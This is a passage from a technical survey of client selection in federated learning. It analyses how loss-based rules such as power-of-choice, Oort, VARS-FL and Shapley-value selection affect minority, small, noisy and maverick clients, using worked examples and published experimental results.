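where D is again the distance from the starting model to the best one. The first part shrinks as training goes on, and a larger ρ̄ makes it smaller. This is the theoretical case for choosing high-loss clients. Cho and colleagues summarise the gain as convergence at a rate of order 1/(Tρ̄), although ρ̄ appears in only one of the three terms in the square brackets. The second part does not shrink with T. It is proportional to Γ(ρ̃/ρ̄ − 1), and it is the price of the bias. Random selection in proportion to data has ρ = 1 everywhere, so its bias term is zero.

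If one model is best for every client, Γ is zero and the theorem implies no bias under any selection rule. This depends on strong convexity, which gives each client a single best model, so training on any one client would find the shared optimum. Training on one client is not guaranteed to find the shared optimum of a neural network, because many different models can fit the same client's data equally well.

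### The theorem in the running example

Suppose the server trains only the client with the highest loss among all 100 in each round. It selects a minority client when w is below 0.5 and a majority client when w is above 0.5. The skew at the optimum, w* = 0.1, is largest when the server selects a minority client. That client's loss at w* is 0.405 and the average loss is 0.045, so ρ̃ = 0.405/0.045 = 9.

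In this example, ρ̄ is zero. When the server selects at w = 0.4, it picks a minority client, and at w′ = 1 that client's loss is zero while the average is 0.45. The bound divides by ρ̄, so it is infinite and gives no information about where training ends. Both versions of the paper state that ρ̄ and ρ̃ are at least 1 for rules that choose high-loss clients more often, and the published version still takes the minimum over all pairs of models. The example shows that this claim does not hold in general.

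The bound remains loose when the server polls fewer clients. With six candidates and three clients selected per round, ρ̄ is about 0.0025 and the bias term is about 90. The true excess over the minimum is 0.005, because the minority supplies 20% of the participants and w settles near 0.2.

If clients take only one local step per round, the definition can be tightened, because the proof then needs the skew only where w = w′. In the first case, with all 100 clients polled and one trained, the smallest skew is then 1, at w = 0.5, where all clients have the same loss. The bias term becomes 0.12 × (9 − 1) = 0.96. The true excess is 0.08, so even the tighter bound is twelve times too large.

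*Adaptive Determinantal Client Scheduling in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a newer bound that measures the bias directly, as the difference between the expected gradient of the selected clients and the gradient of the global objective. In the example, the size of this difference is 0.9 when w is below 0.5 and 0.1 when w is above 0.5, so it never becomes infinite. The theorem bounds the average squared gradient, as is usual for non-convex losses, rather than the distance from the minimum.

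### Where highest-loss selection ends up

Suppose the running example starts at the global optimum, w = 0.1, and each round moves w a tenth of the way towards the selected client's own optimum. The minority clients have the higher loss, so the server trains one of them and w rises to 0.19. The server keeps choosing minority clients as w rises through 0.27, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.47 to 0.52. The majority clients now have the higher loss, and training one of them brings w back to 0.47. After that, w alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53. Smaller steps would bring it as close to 0.5 as desired.

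At w = 0.5 both groups have a loss of 0.125, down from 0.405 for the minority and up from 0.005 for the majority. The average loss has risen from 0.045 to 0.125. This is the minimax solution, the model whose highest client loss is as low as possible, because moving w in either direction raises one group's loss above 0.125. Some training methods change the objective to reach this solution, but here it results from selection alone.

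The solution is w = 0.5 for a minority of any size, even a single client, because the server compares losses without considering how many clients share them. With ten minority clients, each group supplies half of the participants at the end, so each minority client takes part nine times as often as each majority client. This advantage depends on the minority having the higher loss, and the same rules can exclude minority clients that report low losses.

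With fewer candidates, the outcome lies between the two extremes. In *Ordered SGD*, Kawaguchi and Lu (2019) analysed an algorithm that draws a random batch of training examples, keeps those with the highest losses and trains only on them. They proved that it minimises an objective that weights each example by the rank of its loss. If the batch contains all the data and the algorithm keeps one example, this objective is the maximal loss. The same argument applies to power-of-choice when clients hold equal amounts of data and take one full gradient step per round. With d = 2 and m = 1 among 100 clients, the client with the j-th highest loss gets a weight of (100 − j)/4,950, which falls from 2% for the highest loss to zero for the lowest.

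In the running example with one client per round, this gives the following results for small steps:

| Candidates d | Rounds that train a minority client | Final w | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss | Jain's index of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 10% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.19 | 0.327 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.212 | 0.061 | 0.076 | 0.74 |
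| 6 | 48% | 0.48 | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.997 |
| 7 or more | 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

The first extra candidate cuts the minority's loss by 19% and raises the average loss by 9%. Later candidates offer a worse trade-off, and seven candidates out of 100 are enough to reach the minimax solution. The adaptive variant would undo this effect, because selection becomes random again once the server has lowered d to m. Then w drifts back to 0.1 and the minority's loss to 0.405. In the 2022 paper, this counts as removing the bias, but it also removes these minority clients' advantage.

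### Accuracy and speed on Fashion-MNIST

In their main experiment of 2020, Cho and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST among 100 clients with strong label skew (α = 0.3) and trained a small neural network, averaging the results over three random splits of the data. Most of the runs used three clients per round:

| Rule | Clients per round | Rounds to reach 60% | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 172 | 71.2% ± 2.4 |
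| Random | 3 | 234 | 64.9% ± 2.0 |
| Active FL | 3 | 121 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |
| Power-of-choice, d = 6 | 3 | 89 | 76.5% ± 0.9 |
| Mini-batch losses, d = 6 | 3 | 80 | 76.6% ± 0.8 |
| Stale losses, d = 50 | 3 | 98 | 76.6% ± 1.0 |

Power-of-choice with three clients per round was more accurate than random selection with ten. To reach 60% accuracy, it needed 534 model downloads and 267 uploads, while random selection with three clients needed 702 of each. The two variants with lower overhead were just as accurate.

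Under strong skew, six candidates (d = 6) gave better accuracy than larger numbers, which Cho and colleagues say introduced too much bias. Under milder skew (α = 2), accuracy improved with larger d but then levelled off. The 2022 version also tests 100 local steps per round instead of 30. With 100 steps under strong skew, power-of-choice and random selection performed about equally well. Cho and colleagues suggest that longer local training increases the skew towards particular clients and weakens generalisation.

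Differences of a few percentage points may not be reliable here. Random selection of ten clients reached 71.2% accuracy under strong skew and only 63.5% under mild skew, although stronger skew usually lowers accuracy. But the published version repeats the comparison on other data, including photographs, handwritten digits from 500 clients and tweets from 314 Twitter accounts, and power-of-choice beat random selection on each.

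These accuracies were measured on shared test data, so they do not show which clients gained. A simulation with 30 clients and quadratic losses, like those of the running example, gives some indication. Under random selection, clients took part in proportion to how much data they had, whereas under power-of-choice, some clients with little data took part often and the client with the most data did not necessarily do so.

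### Evenness of losses across clients

To measure fairness in the UCB-CS paper, Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on synthetic data spread unevenly over 30 clients, then computed Jain's index on the clients' final losses. An index of 1 means all clients have the same loss.

| Rule | 1 client per round | 2 clients | 3 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Power-of-choice | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
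| UCB-CS | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Stale losses | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Power-of-choice had the most even losses in all three settings, as the running example suggests. UCB-CS had more even losses than random selection with one or two clients per round, but not with three. The stale-loss variant had less even losses than random selection in two of the three cases and converged more slowly. By contrast, it had good accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when clients took 30 local steps. With 100 local steps and strong skew, it fell behind UCB-CS there too, probably because the model changes more between a client's report and its next selection.

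The table gives no measure of variation between runs, and the values for random selection jump from 0.43 to 0.29 to 0.66 without a pattern, so small gaps mean little. With one client per round, both UCB-CS and power-of-choice lowered the loss of the worst-served client compared with random selection. Power-of-choice was the most even rule, with most clients ending near the average loss, but it was not the best for most clients. Under UCB-CS, most clients had very low losses and a few did worse.

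### Later tests of power-of-choice

Other researchers have since found smaller gains. *FedLECC* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Giunta and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules under severe label skew with five random seeds. On Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, power-of-choice reached 60.5% and FedAvg 56.5%, a gain of 4 percentage points against 11.6 in the 2020 experiment. On MNIST, power-of-choice scored lower than FedAvg, at 67.3% against 68.1% with 100 clients and 71.9% against 74.5% with 250. Standard deviations were 2 to 3 points, so both MNIST differences are within the noise and the Fashion-MNIST gain only slightly exceeds it.

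In *VARS-FL*, Lakas and Ferrag (2026) used a less artificial task, in which 100 clients learned to recognise 14 kinds of cyberattack, as well as normal traffic, in data from networked devices. Over three runs, power-of-choice averaged 79.3% accuracy (standard deviation 2.0 points) and FedAvg 76.7% (4.2 points). In one run, the model trained with power-of-choice recognised 95% of port scans, compared with 41% under FedAvg, and 46% of malicious uploads, compared with 15%. But it recognised only 26% of ransomware attacks, compared with 39% under FedAvg, and 1% of password attacks, compared with 7%.

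Lakas and Ferrag argue that a high local loss often means only that the current model does not suit a client's data, and that training on such a client can make the model worse for everyone else. The running example supports both claims, since each step from w = 0.1 towards 0.5 raises the average loss. The extra weight on high-loss clients is therefore an error if the server wants the lowest average loss, but it helps the worst-served clients if the server's aim is to protect them.

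Selection by high local loss does not always favor the clients with the most data. In *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning*, Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues (2026) ran power-of-choice on photographs in 50 classes, with 20 clients, ten candidates and three participants per round. The three clients with the smallest datasets were among those selected most often, because their high losses outweighed their lower chance of becoming candidates.

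## When selection by high local loss leaves minority clients out

Ranking by loss helps a minority client only if its loss is high when the server ranks the candidates and few other candidates have a higher loss. Both conditions hold in the running example, where the minority's loss starts at 81 times the majority's. In other federations, a minority client may have a low loss, the server may never see its high loss, or clients with bad data may outrank it. Experiments have documented some of these failures, others follow from the arithmetic of the selection rules, and a few are only conjecture.

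### Small clients that rarely become candidates

Power-of-choice draws candidate clients in proportion to their data, so it can leave out a small client with a high loss. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the server draws six candidates from 100 clients and trains the three with the highest loss. A client with 0.2% of the data, a fifth of the average share, would be a candidate in about 1.2% of rounds. Over 300 rounds, it would be a candidate three or four times on average, with roughly a 3% chance of never being one. Even if it had the highest loss every time, it would train only in those rounds, whereas uniform selection would train it in about nine.

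In general, a small client becomes a candidate with a probability of about d × p_k, while uniform selection would train it with a probability of m/K. A client that holds less than m/d of the average dataset is therefore trained less often than under uniform selection, however high its loss. With six candidates and three places, that threshold is half the average. With 50 candidates, the client in the example would be a candidate in about 13% of rounds, but it would need a higher loss than at least 47 of the other 49 to get one of the three places.

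This follows from the rule itself, and the one relevant experiment hardly tests it. In Halleryd and colleagues' test on photographs, the server often selected the smallest clients, but it polled half of the 20 clients in every round, so even a client with 3.5% of the data, against an average of 5%, would have been a candidate in nearly 40% of rounds.

Some rules also build dataset size into the ranking. *Oort* (2020) describes a rule that scores clients on both loss and speed. The loss part of the score is

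U_k = n_k × √(average squared loss on client k's examples)

If losses are spread similarly within each client, a user with four messages needs an average loss 100 times as high to match a user with 400 messages, compared with ten times as high under Active FL.

### Clients with few classes

A client that holds only a few classes has an unusual label distribution, but its loss can still be low. If other clients hold the same classes, the shared model soon learns those classes from them.

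A client with few classes can also report a low loss before the model has learned to tell those classes apart. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. After a few training steps on a client with only four of those classes, the model can learn to ignore the other six, which lowers its loss to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 even if it still guesses evenly among the four. This affects rules that rank clients by the loss they report from local training, such as Oort and the stale-loss variant of power-of-choice. Standard power-of-choice avoids the problem because candidates evaluate the shared model before they train.

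Halleryd and colleagues observed clients with few classes dropping out of training. They split MNIST and the photographs, a dataset called ImageNet50, over the 20 clients with moderate label skew (α = 0.5) and trained for 350 rounds. All clients took part in two warm-up rounds, and three per round after that. Besides power-of-choice with ten candidates, they tested two other rules. One ranks clients by the average squared gradient on their examples, an estimate of Fisher information. The other uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure, to pick the clients whose local models represent data least like the global model. Test accuracy over the last 15 rounds was as follows:

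| Rule | MNIST | ImageNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 clients every round | 94.95% | 59.77% |
| Power-of-choice | 91.76% | 53.22% |
| Fisher information | 91.04% | 52.92% |
| CKA | 76.41% | 51.84% |

Of the three selective rules, power-of-choice had the best accuracy on MNIST and the lowest average Gini coefficient for participation, 0.47 against 0.59 for CKA. It still nearly excluded some clients, including one with five of the ten digits and one with four. These clients took part mainly in the warm-up rounds. With equal turns, each client would have taken part in about 54 rounds. Halleryd and colleagues attribute the near-exclusion to the clients' low losses, which they associate with having few digits.

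A Gini coefficient of 0.47 is also not low, since it would result if 47% of clients never trained and the rest trained equally often. Halleryd and colleagues ran no random baseline, arguing that its results vary from run to run. But power-of-choice also draws its candidates at random, and repeated runs would have measured the variation. Randomly selecting three clients from 20 would give a Gini coefficient averaging less than 0.15 over 350 rounds, if the coefficient counts all rounds so far. Power-of-choice therefore spread participation more evenly than CKA in this experiment, but probably much less evenly than random selection would have.

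On ImageNet50, the server favoured a small set of clients early on, but participation under power-of-choice and Fisher information later became nearly uniform. The three rules differ in accuracy by less than 1.5 points there, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

The accuracies cover the whole federation, so they don't show whether the model performed worse for the excluded MNIST clients. Polling limits the possible harm, because if the model became much worse on those clients' digits, their losses would rise and the server would select them again.

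Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, measured the effect of leaving such clients out completely. Of their 100 clients, 90 had an even mix of ten classes and the other ten had only two, four or seven classes. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, random selection from all 100 gave better accuracy than random selection from the 90, but needed more rounds to converge. The accuracy advantage grew with the number of classes the ten clients held. The gain can't come from rare classes, because the other 90 clients held every class. Each client had only 200 examples, so it may have come from having more data.

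### Averages that hide rare examples

The server ranks clients by their average loss, which can hide a small share of examples with very high loss. Suppose 20% of a client's data are rare examples with a loss of 3.0 and the rest are common examples with a loss of 0.2. The client's average loss is 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76. A client with some wrong labels and an average loss of 1.0 would rank higher, even though training on the first client's data would improve the model more.

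Squaring the losses before averaging them, as Oort does, gives more weight to high-loss examples. The first client's root mean square loss is 1.35, which ranks it above the second client if all of the second client's examples have a loss of 1.0. But label noise is often concentrated in some of a client's examples. If 30% of the second client's labels are wrong and those examples have a loss of 3.0, while the rest have a loss of 0.14, its average loss is still 1.0 but its root mean square is 1.65, so it ranks first again.

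No experiment has isolated this effect, although the cyberattack test by Lakas and Ferrag is consistent with it. The two rarest classes were fingerprinting attacks, at 0.1% of the training data, and man-in-the-middle attacks, at 0.2%. In the run with per-class results, the model recognised 10% of fingerprinting attacks and 31% of man-in-the-middle attacks under both power-of-choice and FedAvg. If fingerprinting examples were spread evenly, a client of average size would have about three among its 3,250 examples. Even with a loss of 5 each, they would add only 0.005 to the client's average loss. The classes may also have been too small for any selection rule to help much.

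### Noisy clients that take the places

In the best-documented failure, a client with wrong labels or corrupted inputs can keep a high loss no matter how often it trains, so it keeps ranking at the top and takes places that could have gone to minority clients.

Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026) tested selection by high local loss on CIFAR-10 in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*. They divided the images almost evenly over 30 clients, added strong random noise to the images of six, and trained ten clients per round. When the server used the loss part of Oort's score, it kept choosing the six noisy clients, which reduced accuracy. Random selection did not favour them, but about 93% of random rounds would include at least one.

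The same paper's remedy was to measure gradients once at the start and drop every client whose gradient-based score was less than half the highest. Accuracy improved under both rules, which suggests that the noisy clients had high losses but fairly small gradients. The inequality behind loss-based selection allows this combination. The experiment had no minority clients, so it shows noisy clients displacing ordinary ones.

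How much a minority would lose depends on the number of candidates. Suppose that 20 of the 90 majority clients in the running example have wrong labels. Assume also that every mislabelled client has a higher loss than every minority client, and every minority client a higher loss than the remaining 70. With three places per round, the average shares are:

| Candidates d | Minority's share, all labels correct | Minority's share, 20 mislabelled clients | Mislabelled clients' share |
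|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (random) | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 18% | 39% |
| 10 | 33% | 20% | 62% |
| 20 | 62% | 7% | 92% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When all labels are correct, adding candidates always gives minority clients more places, as long as their loss remains the highest. When 20 clients are mislabelled, the minority's share rises to about a fifth as candidates are added, then falls below its share under random selection.

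*Oort*, however, reports an experiment on photographs held by 14,477 clients in which its selection rule outperformed random selection at every level of label corruption. The researchers flipped either all the labels of some clients or some of the labels of every client. As safeguards, the server caps extreme scores, chooses at random among high-scoring clients, and stops favouring a client after selecting it more than ten times.

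The size of the federation probably explains much of the difference. When a server trains 100 of 14,477 clients per round, an ordinary client takes part less than once in 100 rounds, so the limit of ten selections mostly affects outliers. With ten of 30 clients per round, the average client reaches that limit by round 30. Wilhelm and colleagues also note that Oort keeps favouring corrupted clients until they reach the limit.

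Oort's limit on repeated selection can itself exclude minority clients. A maverick that is the only source of a difficult class keeps returning to the top of the loss ranking, so after ten selections the server stops favouring it, just as it would a corrupt client. This is an inference from the rule, since Oort's tests did not track such clients.

Tsai and colleagues found that leaving out mislabelled clients improves performance, whereas leaving out clients with few classes harms it. They gave 80% of clients systematically wrong labels, for example by relabelling each of the first few classes as the next one. Random selection from all clients then performed much worse than selection from the 20% with correct labels. A server would therefore need to exclude mislabelled clients and keep those with few classes, but loss alone may not separate them. In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025)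 found that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both had higher losses than clients with common data, and that the losses of the first two groups overlapped.

Wu and colleagues simulated rare data by adding random noise to the images of a minority of clients, and Wilhelm and colleagues simulated bad data the same way. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on both noisy and clean images, so a model that ignored the noisy clients would score badly. Wilhelm and colleagues describe no noisy test images. Whether a high-loss client is a source of bad data or a neglected minority depends on whether the finished model has to work on data like that client's.

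Wu and colleagues also tested methods that include every client but change their weights in the average. In one CIFAR-10 setting, 40% of clients had wrong labels on 80% of their data. A method that gives more weight to high-loss clients scored 64.9% on the worse-served type of image, against 59.0% for FedAvg. The standard deviations were 3.3 and 5.1 points, so the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that label noise does not always cancel the benefit of favouring high losses. A method that favours clients with a large generalisation gap (the difference in performance before and after averaging) scored only 41.2%.

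In their 2020 paper on power-of-choice, Cho and colleagues left robustness to future work. They suggested ranking clients by a clipped loss, which would limit how far a single client could stand out. If a noisy client and a minority client both exceeded the clipping limit, they would tie, and the server would choose between them at random.

### Similar clients that fill a round

Clients with similar data tend to have similar losses, so selecting by high loss can fill a round with them. According to *FedLE* (2023), similar data is common among nearby factory sensors, cameras on the same street and phones whose owners have matching preferences. Repeatedly choosing such clients may overfit the model to the majority. No test has measured how often loss ranking fills rounds this way, so this remains a hypothesis.

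Suppose ten similar clients each have a loss of 0.405 and a sole maverick has a loss of 0.40. A server that trains the three clients with the highest loss takes all three from the group, although three nearly identical updates are little more useful than one. If the server polls every client for its current loss each round, the maverick waits only one round, because a single round that moves w from 0.1 to 0.19 lowers the whole group's loss to 0.33. But if the server relies on stored losses, only the three clients that trained have new values. The other seven keep their 0.405, so the group fills three rounds before the maverick is selected.

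Some selection rules are designed to avoid this redundancy. *Emulating Full Participation* (2024) describes FedCor, which models how clients' losses change together and selects the clients expected to reduce the overall loss most. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues combine loss ranking with clustering.

### Outdated losses

Cho and colleagues warned that stored losses can be noisy and stale, and this can work against minority clients. Suppose a minority client in the running example starts from w = 0.1 and takes 30 local steps, each closing a tenth of the remaining distance to its own optimum. It reports its average loss over those steps, 0.07. If two majority clients train in the same round, the averaged model ends at w = 0.32, where the minority client's loss is 0.23. The stored value is already less than a third of the true one, and the gap widens if later rounds train only majority clients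 and w falls again.

A server that polls clients for their current losses detects when a neglected client's loss rises, but one that relies on stored losses detects the rise only if it selects the client again. A client whose data are ambiguous and whose loss never falls below 0.1 would therefore outrank the minority client indefinitely.

Exploration terms, like the one in UCB-CS, are meant to prevent this. Oort's version adds √(0.1 log R / L) to a client's score, where R is the current round and L is the last round in which the client trained. In round 300, the bonus is 0.24 for a client that last trained in round 10, 0.06 for one that last trained in round 150, and 0.04 for one that trained in round 299. Late in training, an absence of 150 rounds therefore raises the bonus by only 0.02. Because the score includes the number of examples, even the 0.24 bonus matters little unless the server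 first rescales the scores.

The evidence that stale losses harm minority clients is indirect. In two of three settings, the stale-loss variant of power-of-choice made losses more uneven across clients than random selection did, but the experiment did not show which clients did worse.

### Local difficulty and usefulness to the shared model

Lakas and Ferrag object to selecting clients by high local loss because it measures how badly the model fits one client, not how much that client's update would help everyone. They add that the harm accumulates, since each round that trains on clients the model fits poorly can leave a worse model for the next round.

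Their alternative, VARS-FL, measures the effect of each update on validation data that the server holds. After each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes how much each returned model lowers the validation loss compared with the previous global model. If the loss rises, the client's improvement counts as zero.
2. It divides each improvement by the largest one in the round, which gives a quality score between a small minimum and 1.
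3. It multiplies the average of a client's last five quality scores by log(1 + the number of rounds in which the client has trained). The result is the client's reputation.

After 15 rounds of random selection, seven of the ten places in each round go to the clients with the highest reputations and three go to other clients chosen at random. Lakas and Ferrag compared the rules on their cyberattack data over three runs of 100 rounds. Each client held between one and 15 classes. Macro F1, in the table below, combines precision and recall for each class and gives all classes equal weight.

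| Rule | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Test loss | Runs that reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.7% ± 4.2 | 0.557 | 0.585 | 1 of 3 |
| Power-of-choice | 79.3% ± 2.0 | 0.593 | 0.591 | 3 of 3 |
| Oort | 68.7% ± 10.4 | 0.518 | 0.812 | 0 of 3 |
| VARS-FL | 81.9% ± 0.4 | 0.642 | 0.494 | 3 of 3 |

Oort's results support the objection. In the run with per-class results, it recognised 84% of malicious uploads, compared with 15% under FedAvg, but its recall fell from 90% to zero for backdoor attacks and from 91% to 10% for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. However, power-of-choice also ranks clients by loss, and it did better than FedAvg on accuracy and macro F1, so the experiment does not show that high loss is a bad signal in general. Oort's use of old losses and dataset size may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

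VARS-FL also differs from the other rules in several ways, including its use of history and random places, so its advantage can't be credited to the validation signal alone. It can overlook minority clients. A client with a single class may return a model that predicts mostly that class, which raises the validation loss and gets the client the minimum score, even if its update would help once averaged with others. The logarithm favours clients that train often, so a client that has trained once needs 4.4 times the quality of one that has trained 20 times to have the same reputation. About a fifth of clients never train in the 15 random rounds, and they can enter later only through the three random places.

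Lakas and Ferrag acknowledge that the validation data must cover all classes, since the server may undervalue clients whose classes are missing from it. A balanced validation set with 150 examples per class gave almost the same accuracy as the original set of 110,407. VARS-FL had lower recall than FedAvg on backdoor attacks, at 79% against 90%. Lakas and Ferrag suggest that the model already handled these attacks well, so clients with examples of them improved the validation loss too little to keep being selected. Ranking clients by loss can neglect some of them for much the same reason.

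### When the rule helps and when it harms

A change to the running example gives a simple test. Let each majority client's loss be c + ½w², where c is a part that no model can remove, perhaps because the majority's data are ambiguous. Adding a constant leaves the slopes unchanged, so the global optimum is still w = 0.1. But the server sees the total loss. If it polls every client and trains the one with the highest loss, w settles where the two groups' losses are equal:

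c + ½w² = ½(1 − w)², which gives w = ½ − c

| Majority's irreducible loss c | Final w | Minority's share of rounds | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.245 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.405 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.451 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0% | 0.500 |

Random selection gives the minority a loss of 0.405 in every row. Ranking by loss is better for the minority when c is below 0.4 and worse when it is above. At c = 0.4, both groups have the same loss at the global optimum. A developer can therefore predict the effect of ranking by loss by first training with random selection and then collecting the clients' losses. Ranking by loss will move the model towards minority clients if their losses are higher than most others', and away from them if their losses are lower, even if further training could have helped them more than anyone else.

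Experiments with correct labels mostly agree with this. In *Diversity-Driven Learning*, Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025) tested power-of-choice on WaterBirds, a set of photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Of the 30 clients, 25 shared this pattern and five had other imbalances. The researchers scored each model on the combination of bird and background on which it did worst. Power-of-choice scored 56.8% and random selection 42.4%. On the other six datasets, random selection scored between 84% and 92% on the worst group. Power-of-choice scored between 0.9 and 2.9 points higher than that on five of them and half a point lower on the sixth. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

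Selecting clients with high loss also tends to rotate them, because training on a client usually lowers its loss. In *Communication-Efficient Multimodal Federated Learning* (2024), choosing the clients with the highest losses spread selection fairly evenly, while choosing those with the lowest losses selected the same few repeatedly. But a few persistently noisy clients can stop this rotation, because training can't reduce their loss and so they keep being selected.

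Selection by high local loss therefore favours minority clients when the losses are current, few clients are mislabelled, and each minority client holds at least m/d as much data as the average client. A larger candidate set d helps small clients get selected, but it also increases the damage from mislabelled clients. In the example with 20 mislabelled clients, polling two or three times as many candidates as places still gave the minority nearly twice its share under random selection, while polling about seven times as many gave it less than that share.

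## Selection by data quality, similarity or measured contribution

Loss-based selection favours clients on whose data the current model performs poorly. Other rules instead favour clients whose updates score well on the server's test data, improve the combined model or stay close to it. Developers use these rules to speed up training and exclude clients with wrong labels, but clients with unusual data also tend to score badly.

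### Accuracy on the server's test data

The simplest measure is the accuracy of each returned model on data that the server holds. Tsai and colleagues base their Quality Score on this accuracy, which the server rescales after each round so that the worst client gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Suppose a client has data from only two of ten classes, and its model learns during local training to predict only those two. The server's test set contains all ten classes in equal numbers, so the model gets at most 20% right, and the client's score is close to 0. Ten clients with one class each would all get the minimum score, although together they cover every class.

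Tsai and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 100 clients holding 500 images each. The first ten clients had one class each, the next ten had two, and so on up to ten classes. The score rose with the number of classes, except for a dip on CIFAR-10 among clients with about eight classes. The researchers attributed the dip to having too few images per class, and it disappeared when they gave each client 1,000 images. In a second test, every client had all ten classes, but the share of wrong labels rose from zero in the first group to 90% in the last, and the score fell steadily. A middling score can therefore result from either few classes or many wrong labels. VARS-FL, the reputation rule of Lakas and Ferrag, has the same weakness.

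### Shapley values

A client's update may be poor by itself and still improve the average. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is meant to capture this. The server lists the round's m clients in every possible order, adds them to the average one at a time, and records how much each one changes the model's performance when it joins. A client's Shapley value is its average change over all orders:

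SV_k = (1/m) Σ [U(S with k) − U(S)] / C(m − 1, |S|), summed over all sets S of the other selected clients

U(S) is usually the negative validation loss of the average of the models in S, or of the previous global model if S is empty. C(m − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|.

In the running example, suppose the model has trained only on majority clients, so w = 0, and the next round selects two majority clients and one minority client. The server's validation loss is the global objective F(w). The middle columns below give the reduction in loss when the minority client joins.

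| Length of local training | Joins first | Joins second | Joins last | Minority client's value | Each majority client's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the way to the client's own optimum | −0.400 | −0.075 | −0.022 | −0.166 | +0.072 |
| A tenth of the way | +0.0050 | +0.0038 | +0.0028 | +0.0038 | −0.0005 |

With short local training, the minority client gets the highest value, as it should, since it alone moves w towards the optimum of 0.1. With long local training, which is the normal case in federated learning, it overshoots the optimum and its value is strongly negative. The majority clients then get positive values even though their models have not changed, because including them dilutes the minority client's update.

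*Game of Gradients* (2021) used Shapley values in its S-FedAvg algorithm to estimate which clients are relevant to the task. *Greedy Shapley Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Singhal, Pandey and Popovski, 2023) went further with GreedyFed.

1. The server trains the clients in turn until each has taken part once. With 300 clients and three per round, this takes 100 rounds.
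2. After every round it estimates the participants' Shapley values from a sample of orders and updates each client's average.
3. From then on it trains the m clients with the highest averages.

S-FedAvg selects clients at random with probabilities that depend on their values, so it sometimes selects a client with a low value again. GreedyFed has no such exploration. The values in a round add up to the reduction in validation loss. This reduction shrinks as the model improves, so the averages of frequently selected clients decline and others eventually overtake them. But GreedyFed would not reselect a client whose only measured value is negative as long as m others have higher averages.

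Singhal and colleagues compared GreedyFed with FedAvg over five random seeds. They trained three of 300 clients per round on the first two datasets and 20 of 200 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Rule | About one class per client (α = 0.0001) | Strong skew (α = 0.1) | Similar data (α = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GreedyFed | 94.1% ± 0.2 | 88.8% ± 0.7 | 94.0% ± 0.3 |
| MNIST | FedAvg | 92.2% ± 1.4 | 88.9% ± 2.1 | 94.8% ± 0.3 |
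| Fashion-MNIST | GreedyFed | 85.2% ± 0.3 | 79.2% ± 0.6 | 84.8% ± 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FedAvg | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.7% ± 5.8 | 85.4% ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | GreedyFed | 50.3% ± 1.0 | 43.9% ± 1.0 | 50.8% ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 41.0% ± 5.5 | 41.7% ± 3.9 | 51.7% ± 0.9 |

GreedyFed was usually more accurate under skew, and its accuracy varied much less between runs. These results are little evidence of how it treats minority clients, though. Even in the first column, about 20 to 30 clients hold each class, so the server can neglect most of them and still learn every class. Singhal and colleagues also used validation data similar to the training data, and they acknowledge that Shapley values can be unfair to mavericks.

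### Why mavericks get low Shapley values

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *Maverick Matters*. They distinguish exclusive mavericks, which alone own one or more classes, from shared mavericks, a small group that jointly owns one class. In this paper, unlike in their 2021 preprint, all clients hold equal shares of the remaining classes.

With 50 clients, ten equally common classes and one exclusive maverick, the maverick holds about 6.6 times as much data as any other client, and 85% of its data belongs to the rare class. If the server selects the maverick and four other clients and weights their models by dataset size, the maverick's model gets 62% of the weight in the average.

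According to the theorem, a maverick's Shapley value is lower than a non-maverick's in the first round and later converges towards it. The proof splits the difference between the two values into three parts. One compares the clients' models by themselves, and the maverick does worse because its model was trained mostly on one class. The other two compare the clients' influence, which is the change in loss when the server adds a client to a group of others.

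This second step is weaker. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues derive that the loss is higher after leaving out a client with skewed data than after leaving out an ordinary one, which would make the skewed client more useful. Its influence is lower only because they define influence as the loss with the client minus the loss without it, so useful clients have negative values. The worked example above also shows that the result can depend on the length of local training. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

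In these experiments, the server selected five of 50 clients at random each round, and one client, the maverick, held all the data for one class. On both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the maverick's Shapley value rose during training but stayed below the average of the five participants until about round 160. Accuracy nevertheless increased when the maverick took part. The maverick trains in about one round in ten, so its Shapley value had been measured roughly 16 times by round 160.

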